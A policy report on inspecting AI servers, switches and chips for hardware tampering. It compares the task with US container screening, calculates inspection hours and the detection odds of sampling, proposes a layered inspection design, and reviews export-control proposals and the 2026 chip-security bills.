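Photography requires opening the cover, but it lets an inspector compare the visible parts with a reference picture. *PCB Component Detection using Computer Vision for Hardware Assurance* (2022) described inspecting many circuit boards for malicious components as slow and error-prone. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so software could probably do more of this work now. But software still can't find what the camera can't see, and *PDNPulse* (2022) noted that surface images miss sophisticated counterfeits.

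*PDNPulse* proposed a cheaper way to detect hidden changes to a circuit board. A technician attaches a probe to the board and measures how its power wiring responds to electrical signals. Adding or replacing a component can change the response. The test uses a standard laboratory instrument rather than X-rays, and it detected altered and counterfeit boards in the researchers' experiments. Testing each board would still take a technician's time.

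X-ray tomography combines pictures taken from many angles into a three-dimensional image. *Deep learning based workflow for accelerated industrial X-ray Computed Tomography* (2023) gives a typical scan time of 30 to 60 minutes for metal parts and reports cutting it by up to 70 percent, to roughly 9 to 18 minutes. These times are only a rough guide for servers, which are bigger and contain many materials. At 30 to 60 minutes per server, one machine running nonstop would need about 7 to 14 months to scan 10,000.

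Somebody also has to interpret the images. *From Talent Shortage to Workforce Excellence in the CHIPS Act Era* (2023) described using X-ray tomography to work out a circuit board's design as a manual process that relied heavily on experts. *PDNPulse* adds that technicians may have to remove components from the board first, which makes it harder to return the server to service.

Imaging the inside of a chip takes much longer than scanning a container. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports imaging an integrated circuit in just over 10 hours, compared with 210 hours in earlier work. It also reports that less than two hours of data would have given nearly the same detail. This is rapid progress, but checking a whole fleet would still be impractical. At 10 hours per chip, imaging 10,000 servers with eight AI chips each would take 800,000 hours, the same as scanning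 a year's US-bound containers at four minutes each. At two hours per chip, it would take 160,000 hours. The real figure could be much higher because an AI chip contains an enormous amount of circuitry.

The slowest check is a teardown, in which specialists take the hardware apart and work out what each part does. *PDNPulse* calls this the most comprehensive method but also slow, expensive and destructive. A customs officer can unload a container and then send the goods on, but a server is unusable once specialists have cut up its chips, so an operator can tear down only a sample of its servers.

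Even that is difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a proposed four-level scheme for auditing AI companies, in which the highest level includes destructive tests of hardware samples. The researchers who proposed it said its highest levels were not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues combines several of these methods. It calls for physically inspecting critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. It also calls for operators to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that security features work, for example that a chip rejects firmware without a valid signature. A small sample is enough to find a design flaw that affects every chip of the same model, but it would probably miss a single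 altered chip among thousands.

### Containers and servers compared

The comparison below assumes that an operator is inspecting its own fleet.

| | Containers bound for the US | AI servers and switches |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 12 million a year | Thousands of servers in a large cluster |
| Variety | Almost any goods, packed in any way | Many units of a few models |
| Who controls the site | Foreign governments and terminal operators | The operator, once the hardware arrives |
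| Who pays | The law doesn't specify | The operator |
| Cost of a day's delay | About 0.5% of the goods' value | About 0.05% of the server's working life, or more if a cluster has to wait |
| How long the item stays within reach | Usually hours or days at the port | Years |
| Reference for comparison | A manifest, but no matching container | A factory record, design files or a known good unit |

Inspectors can spend more time on each server because there are fewer servers than containers. Checking 10,000 servers for 30 minutes each would take 5,000 hours, less than 1 percent of the time needed to scan all the containers.

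An operator can also start inspecting without anyone else's permission. It would bear much of the loss if it missed a tampered unit, so it has a reason to pay for inspection that foreign ports lacked. But the theft of a dangerous model could also harm other people, so an operator that counts only its own losses may spend too little.

This control does not extend to the factory. A speaker at a NIST workshop concluded that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic but "can't do it alone". They need manufacturers to create honest records and protect the keys that sign them, just as CBP needed foreign ports to scan containers honestly. A large buyer can at least write these requirements into its contracts. Thiergart and colleagues advise operators to do so while chips are still being designed, because new security features take years to develop. A smaller buyer may have little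 bargaining power when demand for AI chips is so strong.

If one country inspected another's data centers to verify a treaty, its inspectors would be visitors, as American officers were at foreign ports. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rival countries could both trust a data center only if they were confident that no company in the chip supply chain had introduced vulnerabilities, and gaining that confidence might take years of collaboration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes on-site inspection as feasible now, but labor-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously.

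An operator loses fairly little if a server is delayed before installation. If the server lasts five years, a one-day delay uses up about 0.05 percent of its working life. The operator could lose much more if a whole cluster had to wait for the last few machines, or if demand for computing were especially high when the server arrived. After installation, removing one machine at the wrong moment could interrupt a training run that lasts for weeks. Inspecting machines that are already out of service for repair would avoid most of that disruption, and hardware fails often enough that there would be many chances to do so.

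AI servers stay within reach for a long time, so inspectors can check them repeatedly. This is an advantage over the container mandate, which relied on one scan before loading. If each check had an independent 30 percent chance of finding a tampered unit, ten checks would have a 97 percent chance of finding it. But the results are rarely independent, as with containers that share the same shielding. If attestation cannot detect a particular added chip, repeating it will not help.

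Repeating a check helps more when something has changed. Firmware that was genuine on delivery may be tampered with later, and manufacturers may publish better reference data. If someone discovers a new kind of tampering, the operator can recheck every server it still owns, whereas customs officers cannot go back and check containers that importers have already emptied.

Attackers also have years to reach a server. Technicians and other insiders may handle it, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that a remote attacker could alter its firmware after renting direct access to the whole machine or breaking into its management controller. An inspection on delivery cannot rule out later tampering. John Mica raised the same objection to scanning containers days before they sailed. Regular attestation partly addresses this problem for firmware, but less so for hardware.

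Missing a tampered unit may also be less disastrous than missing a bomb, because a bomb needs to work only once, whereas stolen weights still have to leave the data center. Thiergart and colleagues recommend physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that copying the weights out would take too long to be useful even if other defenses failed. The limit would do little against sabotage, which doesn't require a large transfer of data.

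The most important advantage is that inspectors can compare matching servers. An X-ray image of mixed cargo may contain hundreds of unfamiliar shapes, but an unfamiliar component on a standard circuit board should stand out. However, a trustworthy reference board can be hard to get. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) points out that a known good board has to come from a trusted factory, and that even genuine boards vary because of small manufacturing differences. Its method instead predicts a board's electrical response from the design files, so inspectors don't need a physical reference as long as the files are correct.

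Comparing servers with each other is easier. It can reveal that one server in a batch is different, but it won't detect tampering if every server in the batch was altered in the same way.

### How common is tampering?

Nobody can estimate from the public record what share of AI servers have been tampered with. The record contains only a few government operations, some disputed allegations and very little data from routine inspections.

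The strongest evidence that governments tamper with shipped hardware concerns network equipment. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US government often put surveillance tools in routers and other computer hardware before export. *FPIC* (2022), a paper on the optical inspection of circuit boards, cites implants from a US National Security Agency catalog as examples of attacks possible after manufacture. These sources show that a capable state can tamper with hardware in transit, but they don't give a rate of tampering, and the cases predate today's AI data centers.

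The best-known allegation about servers is much weaker. On October 4, 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that China had planted malicious chips on motherboards made by Supermicro, an American server company whose customers included Apple and Amazon. The story cited anonymous sources in companies and the US government (Fleishman, 2018, *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report*). Supermicro (2018) denied it the same day, saying it had never found such chips and that no customer had told it of any. Apple, Amazon and Elemental, another company named in the story, also denied it.

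Supermicro then had the investigations firm Nardello & Co. look for evidence. MacRumors (2018) reported that the firm tested samples of current motherboards and of versions sold to Apple and Amazon, examined software and design files, and found no unauthorized components or signals. Apple had already said it had "never found malicious chips" in any server. According to Mott, in *Supermicro*, Bloomberg had previously said it stood by its story.

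The denials and the audit are better evidence than the anonymous claims, but they cannot prove that no board was altered. If inspectors test 300 randomly chosen boards and find nothing, they can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1 percent of boards are altered, even with a perfect test. The allegation concerned boards sold to particular customers in 2015, so a sample tested three years later might not have included them.

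Later claims have been less specific. In a July 2025 statement quoted by The Daily Beast, the AI company Anthropic said that Chinese products in the AI supply chain had "periodically" been found to have backdoors, but it gave no number. Wccftech reported that Chinese officials have accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in its AI chips, and that Nvidia denies this. Both the United States and China have a political interest in such accusations, so the accusations are poor evidence without technical details that outsiders can check.

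There is better evidence that outsiders can reach the hardware. Fortune (2025), citing a Reuters investigation, reported that US authorities secretly placed location trackers in some AI chip shipments to catch smugglers. According to Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, people in the supply chain said the trackers were typically in the packaging, but did not know who had installed them or where along the route. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) adds that some were inside the servers. Smugglers learned to look for the trackers and sometimes removed them.

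Rogelberg (2026), in *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*, also describes gangs that hijack shipments of AI hardware and sell it on the black market abroad. Somebody who can open or steal a shipment might also be able to alter it, though neither a tracker nor a theft is evidence of a backdoor.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. But Diamond and colleagues observed that organizations typically accept new devices without using technology to check for unexpected changes, so many would not notice a tampered device. Organizations that did notice might not disclose it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that most AI companies have no duty to report security incidents.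 OpenAI, for example, did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023.

The institute recommends that AI companies and governments share information about incidents and near misses. To show how common tampering is, companies would also have to report how many units they inspected, how they chose those units and which tests they ran. Otherwise their figures would be as hard to interpret as the hit rates from targeted cargo inspections.

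## Which AI hardware should be inspected in full and which by sample?

An operator has to choose how to inspect its fleet without knowing how common tampering is. It can quickly check every server, but taking every server apart would be slow and would damage some of them. The container record suggests a mixed policy, in which the operator quickly checks every server and takes apart a random sample, plus all of the few servers whose compromise alone would do great harm. No published study appears to apply the container record to AI hardware, so the reasoning behind this policy is the author's own.

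### Three ways to choose

Inspecting everything makes most sense if an attacker needs only one tampered unit, because a random 5 percent sample would miss that unit 95 percent of the time. An operator also faces few of the obstacles that stopped container scanning abroad.

The container record supports inspecting every item when the test is quick and automatic, like the radiation check that covers nearly every arriving container. But high coverage means little if a careful attacker can defeat the test. An operator could read only its servers' serial numbers and still claim to have inspected 100 percent of them.

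Random sampling costs less, and an attacker can't learn in advance which units will escape inspection. Of the three methods, only random sampling can show how common tampering is without testing everything. If specialists took apart 500 randomly chosen servers out of 10,000 and found no tampering, the operator could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 60 were tampered with, assuming a perfect test. Sampling might also deter some attackers. A state that has spent years developing an implant may not want to risk even a small chance of discovery, because one find could expose every other unit that carries it.

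Container screening provides little evidence on how well random sampling works, because CBP never relied on it. But CBP's exemptions for trusted companies show how exemptions could weaken a random program. At a data center, the pressure for exemptions would probably come from schedules. A manager waiting for the last rack of servers before a training run will want to skip the inspection, and allowing that would help an attacker.

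The argument for inspecting by risk is that some servers have had far more chances to be altered. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how some customers buy AI chips directly from Nvidia or a server builder, while others buy from resellers, many of them small firms. If inspectors selected 5 percent of servers, and a tampered server were four times as likely as an average one to be selected, a perfect test would have a 20 percent chance of catching it instead of 5 percent.

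CBP's experience suggests a much smaller gain, because its scores flagged bad shipments only 1.75 times as often as harmless ones. Operators also have no confirmed public cases of tampered AI servers to learn from, and a capable attacker would try to use the supplier the operator trusts most.

It is easier to judge which units would do the most damage if tampered with than which are likely to have been tampered with. An attacker can make a shipment look safe by sending it through a trusted company, but can't change how important a switch is. This is a good reason for operators to base inspections on potential damage, even when they don't know which supplier to suspect.

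### A fleet of 10,000 servers

Suppose an operator has 10,000 AI servers and 200 core switches, which carry traffic between large groups of servers. It can test them in two ways. In an external check, assumed to take 15 minutes, a technician looks at the seals and serial number, starts the machine and runs the attestation software. In a teardown, assumed to take 8 hours, specialists open the machine, photograph and X-ray its boards, read the firmware directly from its memory chips, and reassemble it, all without cutting into any chip.

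| Inspection | Units | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| External check of every server | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| External check of every core switch | 200 | 50 |
| Teardown of every server | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Teardown of a random 5% of servers | 500 | 4,000 |
| Teardown of every core switch | 200 | 1,600 |

How much the 5 percent sample achieves depends mostly on how many servers the attacker has altered:

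| Tampered servers | Perfect teardown | Teardown finds 80% | Teardown finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% | 22% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 92% |

*Chance that a random 5 percent sample finds at least one tampered server.*

Sampling works well if an attacker needs to tamper with a hundred servers, but badly if one is enough. Suppose there are 10,000 servers and a teardown always detects tampering. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one tampered server, inspectors would need to take apart about 230 at random if 100 have been tampered with, about 2,060 if ten have, and 9,000 if only one has.

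The last two columns assume that teardowns succeed or fail independently. If all 100 servers had the same alteration, the 98 percent could fall to about 80 percent, as with containers that share the same shielding. Both sensitivities are guesses. NIST has called for standard test articles to measure how well physical hardware tests work, which suggests the industry still lacks them.

An operator can test its inspectors by secretly planting altered servers among the ones they check. If the inspectors found 24 out of 30, their estimated sensitivity would be 80 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 61 to 92 percent. The result would also apply only to the kinds of tampering used in the test.

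No one seems to have published measurements of how long either check takes on an AI server. The nearest figure is from a proposal for inspecting exported AI chips. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that staff would need less than 10 minutes per chip to confirm its identity and look for tampering. At 10 minutes per server, the external check would take about 1,670 hours instead of 2,500.

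Speeding up the slow test would matter more. If X-ray tomography could replace the teardown at one hour per server, scanning all 10,000 would take 10,000 hours, and the case for sampling would be much weaker. But the published scan times are for metal parts, not servers.

The cost of labor is a weaker argument for sampling than these hours suggest, because an operator that can buy the servers can also pay technicians to inspect them. At an assumed $100 an hour, tearing down all 10,000 servers would cost $8 million. CNAS used a price of $40,000 for an export-controlled AI chip in 2023. At that price, the chips in those servers, with eight in each, would cost $3.2 billion, or 400 times as much as the teardowns.

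Delay and damage are better reasons to sample. Twenty specialists, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need two years to tear down all the servers. If each server had to be inspected before going into service, the last ones would lose 40 percent of a five-year working life. The same team could tear down the 5 percent sample in five weeks. Tearing down all the servers in that time would take 400 specialists, and the operator might not find that many. If one teardown in a hundred ruined a server, tearing down all of them would destroy chips worth $32 million, compared with $1.6 million for the sample.

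### A layered design

The operator can combine the tests as follows:

- Technicians give every server and core switch the external check on arrival, which takes 2,550 hours.
- Specialists tear down 500 randomly chosen servers, which takes 4,000 hours.
- Specialists tear down all 200 core switches before installation, which takes 1,600 hours.

The total is 8,150 hours, a tenth of the time needed to tear down the whole fleet. The operator can then repeat the attestation part of the quick check while the machines are running, to catch later firmware changes.

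The quick check is worth doing even if it misses most tampered servers. Checking every server takes 2,500 hours, enough time for about 310 more teardowns, which would cover 3 percent of the fleet. For catching a single tampered server, the quick check is therefore the better use of that time if it flags more than about 3 percent of tampered servers.

That comparison leaves out false alarms, which could take up much of the specialists' time. If the check flagged 1 percent of harmless servers and each alarm led to a teardown, the teardowns would take specialists another 800 hours. At 5 percent, they would take 4,000 hours, as much as the whole random sample. Good repair records would reduce both figures.

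Suppose the quick check flags 30 percent of tampered servers, every alarm leads to a teardown, and a teardown finds 80 percent of tampering. The chance of catching a single tampered server is then

80% × (30% + 70% × 5%) = 27%,

compared with 4 percent for the random sample alone. If the attacker knows how to pass the quick check, the chance drops back to 4 percent. The sample is a backup for that case, and it becomes useful only when there are many tampered servers. A tampered core switch, by contrast, has an 80 percent chance of being found even if it is the only one.

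Core switches are a reasonable choice for full teardown because there are few of them and each handles data from many machines. The best-documented cases of governments altering hardware in transit also involve network equipment. But the right list depends on how the operator has built its network. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for AI chips to encrypt everything they send each other. If the operator's network does this, a tampered switch could disrupt traffic but not read it, and the operator might do better to spend the 1,600 hours on the machines that manage the cluster or hold its encryption keys.

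The operator should choose the sample by random number after delivery, so that suppliers can't know which servers specialists will open. Nobody should be able to exempt a server because it is urgent or comes from a trusted company. A broken seal or an unexplained gap in the shipping record should also lead to a teardown, but in addition to the 500 random ones. If suspicious servers replaced some of the random ones, servers from trusted suppliers would be less likely to be selected.

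Finding one tampered server in a sample does not remove the others, so the operator would have to stop installing servers from the same batch, work out what the alteration looks like, and search the rest of the fleet for it. The search could be much faster than the original teardown because technicians would know where to look.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that the quick check may miss careful tampering. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that firmware reports on itself during attestation, so malicious firmware might hide its own changes. They suggest that inspectors may have to examine the memory that stores the firmware directly, which is a slow test. A single carefully altered server would therefore probably get through the layered design, and the operator has to rely on other defenses against it, such as limits on how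 fast data can leave the building.

Replicas can fool inspectors who check only labels. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with Supermicro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used copied labels and serial numbers to make inspectors mistake non-working replicas for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Starting the machines would have exposed the replicas, which is why the 15-minute check includes that step, but it wouldn't expose a working server with an added chip.

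Another objection is that attackers will avoid whatever the operator inspects most thoroughly. If they know that specialists tear down every core switch, they will choose an ordinary server instead. Tearing down the switches still helps if a server gives access to much less than a switch does, but not if an attacker can move from that server to the rest of the cluster. In that case, every server needs a full teardown too. The layered design therefore only works if the operator has isolated its servers well enough that most of them are not critical. Isolating servers may be a better use of money than inspecting more of them.

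Teardown can also damage hardware or void its warranty. When buying the machines, the operator could negotiate the right to open a certain number of them, which is easier for a large customer. The manufacturer's technicians could do the work under supervision, but the operator might not want to depend on them if it suspects the factory.

Inspecting machines that are already open for repair is worthwhile and avoids extra disruption, but it is not enough on its own. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips each year. At that rate, technicians would replace about 360 of the 80,000 chips in the example fleet every year. The servers they open would not be a random sample, because an implant that causes no faults would never bring its server in for repair. The technician doing the repair might also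 be the person who installed the implant.

Tearing down the core switches without cutting into their chips leaves one gap, since an attacker may have altered a chip at the factory. Baker and colleagues discuss removing a chip's layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so inspectors could save time by taking many copies of the same chip and exposing a different layer in each. This would work well for finding a flaw in the shared design. But inspectors would see only one layer of each chip, so they would probably miss a change to one layer of one chip, even if they selected that chip. They would also destroy every chip they examined.

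### Published proposals for sampling AI hardware

Most published proposals would use sampling to check what AI chips are doing or where they are. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to verify that nobody is breaking agreed rules on training large models. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the fingerprints, and check that nobody had interfered with the logging.

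The number of inspections needed depends on the size of the forbidden training run. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to check 771 of a company's 100,000 chips each year. For a run about 13 times larger, they would need to check only 60, because it would use more chips and so leave evidence on more of them. Shavit estimated that catching the smaller run would take about 232,000 checks a year if there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as those in the first example. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, spending about two hours on each chip, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

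This scheme also combines a check on every chip with a slower check on a sample. Shavit thought that remote reports from the chips might deter most violators, but that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat the chips' security. Most such attacks would leave visible damage that inspectors could find later. Shavit used nuclear safeguards as the precedent, not containers.

The CNAS proposal aims to detect chip smuggling. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, would keep a registry of exported AI chips and ask randomly chosen owners to mail a chip to a nearby US government office at short notice. If 10,000 out of a million chips had gone missing, 229 checks would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 checks a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips.

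CNAS put the total cost at about $10.9 million a year for 500 checks and $11.8 million for 5,000. The cost per check falls from almost $22,000 in the smaller program to less than $2,400 in the larger one because most of the money goes to staff and offices.

Both schemes are designed to detect violations that involve many chips, so a small sample is enough. If smugglers had taken 100 chips out of a million, CNAS's 229 checks would have only a 2 percent chance of finding one missing. The chance of finding a single chip with an implant among a million would be about 0.02 percent, even with a perfect test.

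In later work on export controls, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could give owners 24 to 48 hours to send in a chip, and that inspectors on site could check a random sample of serial numbers. Because of the cost, they would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports. They also suggest checking serial numbers as a first screen, then using cryptographic attestation of a working chip as confirmation.

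The container law left open who would pay for scanning, and inspecting AI hardware raises the same question. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald and colleagues propose that importers of certain products hire private auditors accredited by BIS. That would settle the question, but an auditor who depends on importers for business may be reluctant to report them. CBP worried about a similar conflict of interest when terminal operators offered to scan containers.

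Two other proposals deal more directly with finding implants. Baker and colleagues consider monitoring devices that one country might attach to another's AI chips to verify a treaty. The monitored country would scan the devices for hidden functions and tear down a random sample, much as in the layered design. Thiergart and colleagues build on a general NIST security control that lets an organization inspect at random, at set intervals, after a warning sign (such as a change in packaging or factory location), or in any combination of these ways. Neither proposal gives a sample size or an estimate of how much tampering the inspections would find.

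### The 2026 chip-security bills

Congress has focused on where AI chips go. According to Epoch AI, a research group, allegations of diverted or missing chips covered the equivalent of almost 300,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, although prosecutors have not proved most of these allegations in court. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

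The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that one option is "periodic on-site audits or inventories", which need not be random or at short notice. This is a weakness because an owner who knows the date can move hardware or bring in replicas before inspectors arrive.

Another option is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. The signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. An owner might still fool the system, for example by using unusually fast connections to make a chip seem closer than it is.

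Like the 2007 container law, the bill covers every item of a certain kind and sets a deadline, in this case one year after enactment. The industry has also objected that the technology isn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

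Full coverage is more plausible for AI hardware than it was for containers, because the test can be automatic and the committee's text calls only for techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. In mid-November 2026, negotiators were still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defense act, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require the mechanism to verify whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Even if the mechanism works, it won't find implants, because a tampered server in a permitted location would pass.
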